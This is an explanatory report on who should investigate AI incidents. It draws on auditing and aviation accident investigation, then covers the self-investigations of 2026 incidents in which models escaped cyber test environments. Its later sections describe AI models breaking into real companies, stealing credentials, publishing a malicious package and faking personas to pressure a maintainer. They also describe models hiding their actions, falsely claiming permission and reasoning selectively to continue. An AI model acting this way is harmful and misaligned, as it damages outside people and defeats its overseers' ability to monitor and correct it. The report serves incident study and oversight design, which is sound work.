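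The Act bars auditors of public companies from providing those clients with certain other services, including bookkeeping, financial system design and outsourced internal audit. They may still sell tax advice if the client's audit committee approves. Moore and colleagues criticize the Act because this exception is important, the regulator can grant others case by case, and the one-year cooling-off rule covers only a few top jobs. The company still hires and pays its auditor, although a committee of independent directors, not management, now chooses the auditor. In 2013 Duflo and colleagues wrote that they knew of no enacted reform, in any industry, that fundamentally changed the incentives of outside auditors.

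Sarbanes-Oxley also created a public inspector, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which sets auditing standards, examines a selection of audits and can punish firms. Previously, accounting firms had largely reviewed one another. In 2023 the board's inspectors still judged that auditors had gathered too little evidence in about 46% of the audits inspected. The board deliberately selects many risky audits, so the rate across all audits is probably lower.

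Lamoreaux (2016) studied foreign auditors of companies listed in the United States, comparing those the board could inspect with those whose governments had refused to let its inspectors in. The auditors whom the board could inspect were more likely to warn that a client might fail and to report weaknesses in its financial controls. The countries may have differed in other ways, but the result fits the evidence from Gujarat that auditors are more candid when someone may check their work. Inspection is still a weaker check than repeat measurement, because an inspector mostly reads the auditor's files and may not discover evidence that the auditor never collected.

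The evidence on compulsory rotation is mixed. Sarbanes-Oxley requires a new lead partner every five years but lets the same firm stay indefinitely. Since 2016, the European Union has generally required large listed companies to change firms after ten years, though some countries allow extensions. Moore and colleagues want a fixed term of perhaps five years, during which the client could not dismiss the auditor. The auditor would then have less reason to please the client, and a successor would have no earlier concessions to defend.

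Opponents of compulsory rotation reply that a new auditor does not know the company. Johnson, Khurana and Reynolds (2002) found lower-quality accounts in the first two or three years of an auditor's tenure and no decline after long ones. Several earlier studies had found that audits got worse as the relationship lengthened, and studies of compulsory rotation itself also disagree. Rotation does little for independence if the client chooses each new auditor. Gujarat's rules already forced plants to change audit firms after three years, and auditors still fabricated readings.

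### What carries over to AI developers

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for independent audits of leading AI developers, accepts much of this research. It recommends that audit firms keep audits strictly separate from other work, such as consulting, and avoid relying on any one client for a large share of revenue. It also notes that other industries have had recurring problems when companies choose their own auditors. For audits meant to give high assurance, it would require someone other than the developer to pay, and it calls for progress towards such arrangements by the end of 2026.

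The finding about audit firms that worked under both systems in Gujarat probably applies best to AI developers. Because the same firms worked under both, their integrity doesn't explain why their reports differed. By analogy, the integrity of the people at METR or Apollo matters less than who chose them, who can end their access and whether anyone will check their work.

Repeat measurement might be easier with AI than with pollution, because a stored transcript stays the same while a plant's emissions vary from day to day. A second team could reread a random sample of the transcripts the first team had classified, and the investigators' pay could depend partly on how closely the two teams' classifications matched. If the second team did not know which developer the transcripts came from, it would have no side to take while reading, which is the condition that reduced bias in the lawsuit experiment.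 Hiding the developer's identity would sometimes be impossible, and both teams would still depend on receiving complete records.

This would work only for questions with a checkable answer. Gujarat's engineers could compare each pollutant with a legal limit. Financial auditors have detailed accounting rules, and the experiment on working auditors found bias in cases that those rules left open. AI, unlike financial auditing, has no agreed criteria of this kind, as Cotra pointed out and *Frontier AI Auditing* acknowledges. Deciding whether a model behaved recklessly, or whether the developer should have foreseen it, is therefore more like guessing what a judge will award. The research gives the most reason to expect bias in such judgements, though it is also least useful for removing bias from them.

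AI developers also have far fewer investigators to choose from. In the first year of the Gujarat experiment, 42 audit firms were working at the plants, and more auditors wanted to join the new system than it needed. Perhaps two or three groups are qualified to investigate a serious AI incident, and choosing among them at random would achieve little if they all relied on the same developers for access. Investigators also have no regular schedule of work, like annual audits, from which to build a record of accuracy.

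The shortage makes the usual rules on conflicts harder to apply. Many of the leading experts own shares in AI developers, and *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that excluding them all could leave too few auditors. It therefore proposes banning only lead auditors from holding shares directly in the developer they audit, and letting other team members take part if they disclose their holdings. The experiments on disclosure suggest that it is a weak safeguard. Accountants often treat 10% or 15% of a firm's fees as the most it can safely earn from one client, but an evaluator with only a handful of possible clients could hardly stay below that.

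A strict ban on auditors selling other services, modelled on Sarbanes-Oxley, would affect organisations such as Apollo that also offer monitoring software. There is stronger evidence for taking the choice of investigator away from the developer and for checking the investigator's work. If regulators can impose only a few rules on such a small field, they would do better to start with those two measures.

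More truthful reports may not be enough either. In Gujarat the regulator usually threatened to close plants that exceeded a limit more than tenfold, or cut off their power, but it rarely did so to plants that were slightly over. The dirtiest plants cleaned up and the others hardly changed. An accurate report on an AI incident may similarly change little if the developer expects no consequences from it.

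## How aviation investigates accidents with the manufacturer's help

After a plane crash, the people who best understand the aircraft usually work for the company that built it, and that company may owe hundreds of millions of dollars if the design was at fault. The United States lets the manufacturer help gather the facts, but leaves running the investigation and writing the conclusions to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorization of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB)*, Congress separated the agency from the Department of Transportation in 1974 so that it could criticise the department without an apparent conflict of interest. The department includes the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates airlines and aircraft makers.

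The board borrows experts partly because it is small. NTSB's *The Party System* says the board has about 400 employees for some 2,000 aviation accidents and incidents a year and another 500 on railways, roads, ships and pipelines. In *Remarks of Jim Hall, Chairman*, Hall doubted that the board could finish its investigations on time without either outside specialists or far more money.

### How the party system works

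Even before investigators arrive, the regulation published by NTSB (2022) requires the airline or other operator to preserve the wreckage, the flight recorders and every internal document about the accident. Nobody may move wreckage except to free people, prevent further damage or protect the public. The board then takes custody, and it alone decides when and how anyone tests the evidence or extracts data from it. It can also enter property, copy records and issue subpoenas, and it gets access to witnesses before other federal agencies.

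The investigator-in-charge, an NTSB employee, next chooses the "parties", organisations whose staff, activities or products were involved and that can supply technical experts. Only the FAA has a right to take part. After an airliner and an Army helicopter collided over the Potomac River in January 2025, the parties included the airline, the Army, the FAA, the aircraft and engine manufacturers, and the unions for pilots and air traffic controllers (Daily Journal, *The role of the NTSB in aircraft accident litigation*).

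The board excludes lawyers, insurers and anyone representing people with claims. It also excludes most corporate executives and, except in extremely rare cases, outside consultants. Where feasible, a company may not send someone who was directly involved in the accident. Victims' families cannot send experts either. Courts have upheld that rule, even though dismantling an engine can destroy evidence the families might need in a lawsuit.

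Each company representative signs the NTSB's *Certification of Party Representative*, which forbids withholding relevant information and states that the signer is not taking part to prepare for litigation. The company also agrees not to claim legal privilege later over anything it learns through the investigation. If it reviews the accident itself, it must tell the investigator-in-charge and hand over the findings.

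The experts then join groups, each of which documents one aspect of the accident under an NTSB chairman. Members report what they find to the chairman, compile a common set of notes and sign them. A member who disagrees still signs, but writes the objection into the notes. A company may pass information to employees who need it to correct a safety problem, so repairs don't have to wait for the final report, but only the NTSB may brief the press.

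After the parties check the factual reports for accuracy, their part in the investigation largely ends. NTSB staff analyse the facts and draft the final report without them. Any party may submit its own proposed findings, probable cause and safety recommendations, which go into a public file. The board's five members, whom the president nominates and the Senate confirms, vote at a public meeting on the cause and on any changes to the staff's draft (NTSB, 2024). The parties can watch the meeting but cannot speak to the board members.

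Companies can mark material as a trade secret, but the NTSB may still disclose it, after ten days' notice, if it needs the material to support a key finding, a recommendation or the probable cause. The NTSB's *Investigation Procedures* (2017) records that Boeing wanted to limit this power to cases of imminent risk to travellers. The board kept the broader power, though it says it usually negotiates with the company and publishes as little as it needs. When an AI developer has a right to redact, by contrast, the developer makes the final decision and the investigator has to negotiate with it.

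The board can expel a party that breaks the rules. In January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 MAX. That June, after Boeing gave reporters unreleased details and speculated about the cause, the board cut off the company's access to investigative information and barred it from questioning witnesses at the public hearing. The board could do this without losing its own access to evidence because it could still subpoena Boeing's records. If an outside evaluator had a dispute with an AI developer, the evaluator would lose access.

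### Annex 13

Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty on civil aviation, sets the international rules for accident investigations. The country where an accident happens normally leads the investigation. The countries where the aircraft was registered, designed and built, and the airline's home country, may each send a representative, who can bring advisers from the companies involved. When a Boeing aircraft crashes abroad, the NTSB usually sends the American representative, and Boeing's engineers work under the NTSB's direction.

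Under Annex 13, the sole objective of an investigation is prevention, not apportioning blame or liability. Each country must have an investigation authority independent of its aviation regulator and of anyone else who could interfere. That authority must control its own inquiry and keep it separate from any court case or disciplinary proceeding. Investigators can still conclude that a pilot made an error or that a manufacturer chose a poor design, but they do not decide whether either one broke the law or owes compensation.

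Governments can also have a stake in an investigation's findings. Ethiopia investigated the 2019 crash of a Boeing 737 MAX operated by its state-owned airline, and the United States took part as the country that built the plane. Annex 13 lets participating countries comment on the draft report and have their disagreements attached to the final one. In December 2022 the NTSB complained that Ethiopia had not attached the current version of its comments, and published them itself. The comments said the report paid too little attention to the crew's performance. The international body behind Annex 13 cannot force a country to comply, but readers could compare the two accounts because the NTSB had published its own.

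### RAND's study of the party system

In the late 1990s the board paid RAND, a research institute, to examine whether the parties' interests were compromising its work. The controversy had grown during the investigation of TWA flight 800, a Boeing 747 that exploded off New York in 1996, killing all 230 people aboard. Investigators wanted to know whether air-conditioning equipment could have heated the fuel tank above it and produced flammable vapour. Salon's *Crash course in ethics* (1999) reports that Boeing told the board it had no studies on the question, although it had one. Getting the study released took three years and involved a Senate subcommittee chairman, Congress's audit agency and a freedom-of-information request. Boeing blamed a miscommunication between its commercial and military divisions.

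Norman Mineta, who had overseen the board as a congressman, defended the party system to Salon, saying that the parties' opposing interests kept everyone honest. An airline, for example, has reason to challenge a manufacturer that blames the pilots. Hall, another defender, pointed out that Boeing had discovered in its own tests how the 737's rudder could jam, and had reported it even though the redesign cost well over $100 million. But Doug Herlihy, a former NTSB investigator, said that company representatives delayed, shaded the truth or misled investigators "all the time".

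Mineta's argument works only when another party knows enough to object. An airline's engineers know how an aircraft behaves in service, but they could hardly contradict Boeing about a study they had never heard of.

RAND's *Safety in the Skies* (Lebow, Sarsfield and colleagues, 2000) concluded that the arrangement worked well in most circumstances, despite conflicts of interest that could damage an investigation or appear to damage it. The Congressional Research Service quotes RAND's concern that the danger from these conflicts had grown as crashes became more expensive and the board's findings more important in lawsuits.

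They recommended keeping the parties but making the board less dependent on them. Government laboratories, universities and independent consultants would join investigations as full members, after a nationwide survey of who had the right skills. The board would also train its staff better, modernise its methods and explain causes more fully. Cynthia Lebow, who led the study, had told Congress that NTSB staff worked 52 hours a week on average and that many of the most experienced received no training. She opposed admitting experts hired by victims' lawyers, because she thought lawyers would rush to sign up clients.

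The board adopted only part of this. By 2007 it had formal agreements with NASA and close ties to military laboratories, and it regularly consulted academics. But the Congressional Research Service found that these outsiders still mostly played supporting roles, while manufacturers and airlines remained central. In 2017 the board revised its regulations, which now require parties to disclose their internal reviews and list withholding information as a reason to remove a party. Those changes address the kind of conduct that caused trouble in the TWA case, though a company could still keep quiet about a study that nobody else knew existed.

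Companies are kept out of the analysis, but they have still tried to influence the result. After American Airlines flight 587 crashed in New York in 2001, the airline and the manufacturer, Airbus, lobbied board members over the wording of the report. In a split vote, the board changed the order of causes its staff had recommended, giving more weight to the design of the rudder controls and less to the airline's pilot training. Its former chairman, Ellen Engleman Conners, said that lobbying had delayed investigations but never changed a result. The new order also matched the recommendations the board was about to issue, which gave the majority a reason for the change apart from the lobbying.

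### The Boeing 737 MAX

The party system uses company employees as sources of fact. When the FAA approves a new aircraft, it also relies on company employees to judge the design. The agency has too few engineers to check every part, so it authorises some of the manufacturer's employees to do many of the checks on its behalf. About 1,500 people at Boeing had this role when the 737 MAX was under development. Boeing paid their salaries and managed their careers, and an FAA office of about 45 people oversaw them.

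The MAX had new software that pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the plane was climbing too steeply. The software relied on one sensor at a time. False readings triggered it on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total.

In September 2020 the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure published its report on the aircraft. It disclosed a 2016 Boeing survey in which 39% of the authorised employees who responded perceived undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. The committee also found that in a 2012 simulator session, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated wrongly, and called the result catastrophic. At least four authorised employees knew about this, but the committee found no evidence that any of them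 told the FAA.

In 2019, an international panel of aviation regulators reported signs of undue pressure. But in January 2020, a committee appointed by the Department of Transportation concluded that the FAA had followed its procedures and that delegation was an effective system worth keeping. Even if the FAA did follow its procedures, those procedures allowed important information to stay inside Boeing.

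Congress kept delegation but changed its terms in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020. The FAA must now approve each employee a large manufacturer chooses for this work, and assign its own advisers to stay in contact with them. A supervisor who interferes with those employees' duties can be fined. Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information, and their employees gained whistleblower protections. The FAA must also examine a manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react before it delegates the approval of a critical system.

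These changes reduced the pressure but did not end it. An expert panel set up under the Act reported in February 2024 that Boeing had reorganised the management of its authorised employees, but that managers could still retaliate through pay and layoff decisions. This fits the evidence from auditing that rules on conduct do less while the company still controls the rewards. The distinction between supplying facts and judging them matters in AI too. A developer's engineers could explain their logs to an outside investigator under something like the party system. If the same engineers also decided whether the test environment had been safe enough, they would be in the position of Boeing's authorised employees.

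### Keeping witnesses candid

Aviation law restricts how others can use what people tell investigators, so that people will keep talking to them. In the United States, lawyers in a suit for damages may not use the board's report or its finding of probable cause as evidence. US law also restricts publication of cockpit voice recordings. Annex 13 protects witness statements and recordings from uses outside the investigation unless a competent authority decides that the benefit of disclosure outweighs the harm to the current investigation and future ones.

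The protection is limited. Lawyers in the United States can still use much of the factual material that investigators gather, and prosecutors can conduct their own inquiries. A witness at an NTSB interview may bring a lawyer or other representative. That person may not add to the testimony or argue for the witness's employer, which gives an employee some room to contradict the company.

Confidential reporting is meant to catch mistakes before anyone is hurt. Since 1976, American pilots, controllers and mechanics have been able to report their mistakes to NASA, which removes identifying details before sharing the reports. The FAA chose NASA because NASA has no power to punish the people who report. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension. The programme does not cover accidents or crimes. NASA has received more than two million reports,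 though some pilots doubtless file mainly to protect their licences.

Denmark provides better evidence that protection makes people more candid. In 2001 it passed a law that guaranteed confidentiality and removed most penalties for aviation staff who reported their mistakes. Peter Majgård Nørbjerg, who worked for the country's air traffic control company, wrote that controllers there had filed about 15 reports in the year before the change and more than 900 in the year after. Flying could not have become that much more dangerous in a year, so most of the increase must have come from people reporting what they had previously kept quiet. But reporting also became mandatory and easier at the same time, so the protection may not explain the whole increase. The figures also do not show how many accidents the reports prevented.

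In the Alaska Airlines case, Boeing could find no record of who had removed and refitted the panel. The board is independent and has subpoena power, but it still depended on factory workers being willing to explain what they had done. In March 2024 its chair, Jennifer Homendy, told senators she was concerned that the focus on individual names would discourage Boeing employees from talking.

### How far the comparison holds for AI

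The most important difference between aviation and AI is that people notice a plane crash, whereas a model can break into a computer without its developer or its victim knowing, as Anthropic's cases show. An AI accident board would therefore first need a way to learn that an accident had happened, but proposals for such a board deal mainly with its powers once an investigation begins.

AI incidents may also be far more numerous than aviation accidents. The NTSB already has to ration its attention, and Arnolt Center's *Fly By* puts the agency's investigative staff for aviation at fewer than 100. Officials say they give priority to events likely to lead to industry-wide recommendations. An AI board could do the same, but sorting the incidents would itself be a large investigation, because a developer may have millions of minor cases of agents ignoring instructions and little idea which of them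 matter.

Regulations specify what a flight recorder must store and require it to survive a crash, whereas AI developers largely decide for themselves what to log and how long to keep it. Aviation can still lose evidence despite these rules. The voice recorder on the Alaska Airlines plane kept only two hours of sound and had recorded over the accident before investigators got to it. Congress responded that year by requiring recorders that hold 25 hours. Some aircraft evidence is electronic, and Lebow warned in 1999 that electronic faults could pass between systems and leave no trace of where they began.

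AI investigators have some advantages over aviation investigators. They can reread a transcript or rerun a model as often as they like, whereas dismantling an engine can make later tests impossible.

The party system could be adapted to an incident like the one at Hugging Face. OpenAI's engineers would explain the models and the evaluation, Hugging Face's would explain the intrusion, and both would work under an investigator employed by neither company. Because the companies have opposing interests, each would help check the other's claims about the break-in. Hugging Face could do much less to check claims about training, because only OpenAI has the data. Investigators would need independent specialists to check those claims, as RAND recommended for aviation.

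The lessons from an AI investigation may also go out of date sooner. Airlines fly the same type of aircraft for decades, so a report that takes two years can still prevent many accidents. An AI developer may have replaced the model by then. Findings about isolation, logging or how staff respond to alerts would stay useful for longer than an explanation of one model's behaviour.

Candour may be the hardest part of aviation's approach to copy. *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (McGregor, 2026) draws on eight years of running the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms involving AI. McGregor says companies and governments have not built and shared their own collections as he had hoped, and he blames the fear of lawsuits. He advises companies to have their lawyers turn incidents into engineering requirements without increasing the company's liability. He advises governments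 to start with security incidents, where reporting is already familiar and less contentious. Only a legislature can give employees' accounts the kind of protection that Denmark gave its air traffic controllers.

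## What organisations found when they investigated themselves in 2026

When AI models attacked real organisations in the summer of 2026, no equivalent of the NTSB existed to take charge, so the organisations responsible investigated themselves. Anthropic left the most detailed record. It published three accounts, on 30 July, 31 August and 9 September, and over that time it changed its mind about why the incidents had happened. Two organisations that test models, Irregular and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), also had to examine their own work.

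### Anthropic's two searches

OpenAI's disclosure of 21 July prompted Anthropic to look for similar cases in its own cybersecurity evaluations. Anthropic began its review on 23 July and stopped all such evaluations that day, after finding transcripts in which a model might have reached the internet. By the next day it had identified three incidents, which involved six of the 141,006 runs it reviewed, or about one in 23,500.

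Anthropic wanted to publish quickly and had too many transcripts to read, so it relied on AI agents to search them. The search missed the set of transcripts containing the fourth incident, which surfaced in August as staff prepared for METR's review. Anthropic dates the incident to January, three months before the incidents it had described in July as the earliest.

The second search covered roughly 481 million transcripts, including everything from Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, many evaluations unrelated to cybersecurity, and records of models in training. A first pass selected 9.2 million transcripts, about 2%, that showed signs of internet access, such as web addresses. Anthropic's model Claude then reviewed those and found the four known incidents again, but nothing else as serious. This is a useful check on the method, but it is weak evidence of how well the search would detect kinds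 of failure that Anthropic had not yet seen.

In August Anthropic had reported less serious cases, in which models in its internal evaluations exploited various faults in how staff had set up the sandboxes. It said none of these cases led to a break-in elsewhere.

### The four incidents

All four incidents happened in capture-the-flag exercises that Irregular had built. Each prompt told the model that it had no internet access, which was false, and none limited where it could look for the flag.

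| Model | What went wrong with the task | What the model did | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | The fictional target had almost the same name as a real company | Broke into the company's web application and took credentials and user data; in one run, also deleted a user's account | In the run Anthropic studied most closely, the company's system stopped responding |
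| Claude Mythos 5 | A document in the exercise told staff to install a Python package that did not exist | Published a malicious package under that name, then used a security company's leaked credentials to enter its database | PyPI removed the package within an hour; the session timed out while the model was preparing another |
| An internal research model | The target machine shut down automatically after 24 hours | Scanned about 9,000 other targets and broke into one company's system | The model recognised that the company was real and stopped |
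| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | The model accidentally cut off its own target, and the command for abandoning the task did not work | Tried eight times to give up; also broke into an outsider's machine, collected passwords and read one person's details | The model used up its allowance of text |

Three of the models had got stuck before they turned to real systems. Opus 4.7, for example, attacked its intended target for about 1,800 actions without success. Anthropic later replayed the research model's run with a new instruction that let it abandon an impossible task without penalty, and every time the model abandoned the task within four turns of losing its target. That instruction might therefore have prevented the incident, which supports treating at least part of the problem as operational.

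Mythos 5 made the most elaborate effort. To publish its package, it needed a PyPI account, which required an email address, which in turn required a phone number. It tried and failed to find cryptocurrency to pay for a number, but eventually found a disposable email service that PyPI had not blocked. Fifteen outside machines installed the package. Anthropic believes they all belonged to security companies that routinely install new packages to check for malware. The harm could have been much worse if ordinary programmers had installed it first.

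### From operational failure to biased reasoning

In July Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure" than to a failure of alignment. (A harness is the software that connects a model to its tools.) The prompts had contained false information, and the models kept describing real systems as simulated in their written reasoning. Anthropic was also somewhat reassured that the research model, the newest of the three models it then knew were involved, had stopped after identifying its target as real.

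In July, Anthropic criticised how far Mythos 5 had gone and quoted the model's reasoning that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay", so some of the evidence against the first diagnosis was available from the start. But the model had then convinced itself that the internet was fake, and Anthropic accepted that this belief was sincere.

On 31 August Anthropic moved partway towards a harsher view. It now blamed an operational security failure, motivated reasoning and a willingness to cause harm to complete a narrow task. It had not yet determined whether the models had knowingly ignored signs that their targets were real.

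When Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* on 9 September 2026, it had settled on two alignment failures. One was biased reasoning, in which a model reads the evidence selectively to justify what it is doing. The other was recklessness, a tendency to keep pursuing the task even when this could cause harm. Anthropic admitted that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed", and explained that its first analysis was limited because it wanted to disclose quickly.

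#### The tests behind the new diagnosis

The July diagnosis depended on Mythos 5 having sincerely mistaken the internet for a simulation. To check whether the model could tell the difference, Anthropic showed each tool result from the incident, without the surrounding context, to a fresh copy of it. The copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly said this in only three cases, about 1% of its actions. The comparison is a little unfair, because researchers asked the copies directly, while the original model often did not address the question. But the original described the results as part of the simulation in 72% of its actions, so not being asked explains only part of the gap.

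Anthropic also paused the transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Soon after Mythos 5 committed to uploading the package, it said they might in about 88% of its answers. Some 180 actions later the figure was about 15%, and it was close to zero by the time the model published the package, even though the evidence that the internet was real had grown. The model admitted possible harm 27% of the time, instead of 13%, when researchers described the question as a private note that its operators would not read.

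The strongest evidence against the July diagnosis came from resampling, in which researchers restart a model partway through a transcript after changing the information it sees. Just before Mythos 5 committed to the upload, they added clues that its target was real, such as genuine security certificates. The share of replays in which the model said the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. Yet it went on to act outside its sandbox in about 45% of replays, with or without the clues. If a mistaken belief that the target wasn't real had caused the attack, weakening that belief should have made attacks less frequent.

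When researchers added a line telling Mythos 5 plainly that it had reached a live machine on the public internet, the model never uploaded the package by its original route, though in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to do so. A reminder to touch only the systems named in the task stopped the model 90% of the time when it was the last thing the model read, but only 40% of the time when it came three turns earlier. Anthropic suspects that the model's momentum contributed to its biased reading of the evidence.

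Interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal activity, added less. One tool translates that activity into ordinary sentences. In 44 of the 234 actions where Mythos 5 explicitly called its environment simulated, the translation indicated that the environment was real. This result adds little to the case for biased reasoning. The translations can contain false information, and Anthropic treats the result as weak evidence.

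The other models failed in different ways. Opus 4.7 usually acknowledged that the company it was attacking was real, but in 75% of its answers it claimed to have permission. When researchers asked who had given it permission, it admitted every time that nobody had. When researchers added a notice to the company's system forbidding access, the share of replays in which the model touched the real site fell from about 69% to 23%.

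The research model's behaviour was less reassuring than Anthropic had thought in July. When researchers replayed the run from the point where the model had stopped, it stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of the replays. Anthropic notes that a model with a small chance of stopping at each step might still stop eventually, but it now thinks the original outcome may have been lucky.

AI models graded many of the results from these experiments, and staff could not check every grade. Anthropic says that in practice it trusts a model's written reasoning and follow-up answers more than resampling, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. But both depend on the model being honest, and relying on a model's account of itself misled the company in July.

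### Looking for the cause in training

Anthropic could search for causes in Mythos 5's training episodes, which outsiders rarely see. It found mild forms of biased reasoning in about 2% to 3% of them. The rate did not rise during training, which suggests that training was not directly rewarding the habit. In about 0.025% of episodes, the model justified reckless or dishonest actions on the grounds that its surroundings were simulated. Most of these episodes were computer tasks whose faults made the intended solution impossible. The websites used in training were in fact fake, so the model may have learned to assume this whenever it was unsure.

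Anthropic's most revealing finding concerned its choice between two versions of Mythos 5. It had trained the first on tasks designed to teach the model to respect limits, for example by rewarding it for accepting that a task was impossible. It left these tasks out of the second version's training, partly because weak evidence suggested that they made the model lazy. The second version did slightly worse on alignment tests, but employees found it much more usable, and Anthropic chose it. The company now calls removing the tasks "a mistake stemming from imperfect information". In a later experiment, a version trained with a wider range of such tasks averaged about 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, where lower is better, compared with about 4.1 for the version Anthropic had chosen.

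This is some of the best evidence in favour of self-investigation. An outsider reading transcripts of the incident would have had no reason to suspect a second version existed. Anthropic also gained little by disclosing it, since the disclosure suggests that the company put usability ahead of caution.

Anthropic could also test a possible cause by training a model. It suspected that flawed training tasks, which a model can pass by cheating, make models more willing to break rules elsewhere. It trained a model on 80 such tasks and reported in August that the model would break out of a simulated sandbox and attack other systems. In September, in a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face break-in, a model trained to cheat carried out the attack in 38% of runs, while the eight ordinary models never did. These results show that cheating in training can produce such behaviour, but not that it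 caused the four incidents, and Anthropic did not claim to have found a single root cause.

In the August account, the organisation also admitted that automated monitors had flagged some of the flawed training tasks, but human reviewers had dismissed the flags as false alarms. As a result, the tasks stayed in use for longer than they should have.

### Which teams did the reviewing

Anthropic did not say in July which of its teams had conducted the review, or whether staff who had arranged the evaluations took part, so outsiders cannot judge how far people were reviewing their own work. It said it had worked with Irregular, so the firm whose environments had failed helped to investigate the failure. The August account describes what several teams had done to improve security and training but does not identify the team examining the incidents.

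The later work is easier to attribute to a team. Anthropic published the September assessment under the heading "Alignment" and credits its Alignment team with a further assessment in October, which dealt with AISI's incident. Those labels indicate who studied the models' behaviour, but they do not establish who ran the search of 481 million transcripts, a different job that requires knowing where the company keeps its records.

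### Irregular and its test environment

Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* focuses on the exercise in which a fictional company shared its name with a real website. The exercise tested whether a model could help a malicious employee steal data from a company's database. Irregular normally checks that an invented name is not in use, but this time it missed a little-known site. It adds that new websites appear constantly, so a name that is unused when engineers design a test may be taken by the time someone runs it.

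Irregular also explains why nobody noticed the incidents. Developers usually want results from thousands of simulations within 48 to 72 hours. Incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 of the advanced simulations, often after hundreds of turns. A hacking test's logs are full of attacks by design, so ordinary security software flags almost everything and cannot distinguish an attack that has gone outside the test.

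The same fault affected other developers. Two days after Anthropic notified Irregular, Irregular told OpenAI that OpenAI's models had also reached the internet. According to OpenAI (2026), a model had exploited a real website that shared the fictional target's name, then found and used credentials for operating the site. *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (Office of Rep. Lieu, 2026) reports that Meta also blamed an independent testing company's misconfiguration for a break-in by Meta's model. A firm that tests models for several developers can repeat the same mistake in all their tests, though it is also well placed to warn them.

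Irregular concludes that the name-clash incident revealed nothing particularly notable about any specific model, because the website was poorly protected and most advanced models could have broken into it. That is a reasonable point about the models' abilities, but it does not explain why Opus 4.7 attacked a company it recognised as real, which Anthropic came to regard as reckless. Irregular's conclusion suits the developers who pay it, although it also leaves more of the blame with Irregular.

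Anthropic attributed the internet connection to a misunderstanding with Irregular, which has promised to agree on each test's set-up more clearly with its customers. Neither firm explained who had misunderstood what, or which of them should have confirmed that the connection was closed. Two companies that investigate together and want to keep working together have little reason to press each other for an answer. An investigator with access to both firms' messages could probably find out.

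### The AI Security Institute and its own test

AISI, a public body that sells nothing to developers, also had to investigate a failure of its own. On 28 July its security staff noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The team running the evaluation began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes, and staff contained the incident within about an hour. AISI published its findings on 4 August.

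Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions that AISI judged out of bounds, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to slip malicious code into a real open-source project. It invented several people to press the maintainer to accept the code, and when someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the code. One agent left public messages offering to cooperate with other agents on the same challenge, and it left accounts that later agents found and used.

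AISI acknowledged its own part in this. It had been too slow to reconsider its policy of allowing internet access as models improved, and it had no system designed to monitor the evaluation as it ran. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that no solution existed within the rules. But agents also overstepped in runs with correct instructions, so AISI did not blame the prompt alone.

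The agents' activity had begun on 25 July, three days before the alert, and AISI noticed it only because an agent used Tor. Less conspicuous activity might have gone undetected for longer. AISI had since scanned around 40,000 past transcripts, containing nearly four million messages, for older cases, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. A public body can also be slow to tell others what it has found. OpenAI says that AISI did not tell it about GPT-5.6 Sol's actions until 3 August, six days after the alert and one day before publication.

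In October, AISI published a fuller investigation, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026). The researchers replayed the run from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code. During long runs, software periodically replaces a model's working record with a summary. The researchers edited that summary to add up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. After about four edits, the model usually acknowledged, if asked, that an attack would be harmful and out of bounds. With all 16, it still attacked in every replay. When the summary also included an instruction not to attack, the model still attacked in 3 of 25 replays.

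Anthropic had found in September that one plain statement was enough to stop the PyPI upload by its original route. AISI's result is much less reassuring, but the two do not directly contradict each other, because the experiments used different incidents and gave the model the information in different ways.

The October work also complicates Anthropic's claim that its newer models behave better. In Anthropic's simulated hacking tests, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1, though Anthropic warned against relying on the exact figures. Järviniemi and colleagues found that Opus 5.5 improved further, never attacking in their replays, but they suspect this was partly because it more often identified the replay as a possible test. Developers have an interest in reporting that their latest product has fixed the problem,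 so it helps that this caution came from someone else.

Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) on the same day, 23 October. It judged Mythos 5's behaviour severe, according to *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026). In September, the company had been somewhat reassured that Claude never tried to conceal its actions in the four earlier incidents. It had left AISI's case, in which the model did hide its actions, for a later report. The two organisations shared their findings while they worked, and a few researchers at each could read the unredacted transcripts. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than if they had worked separately, but each had a reason to correct the other, since Anthropic was responsible for the model and AISI for the test.

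### How well self-investigation worked

Both Anthropic and AISI published within about a week of starting to investigate, probably before an outsider could have begun. Anthropic later replaced its explanation with a less flattering one, before METR had published any findings on the incidents. It also released the Mythos 5 transcript so that others could check its analysis.

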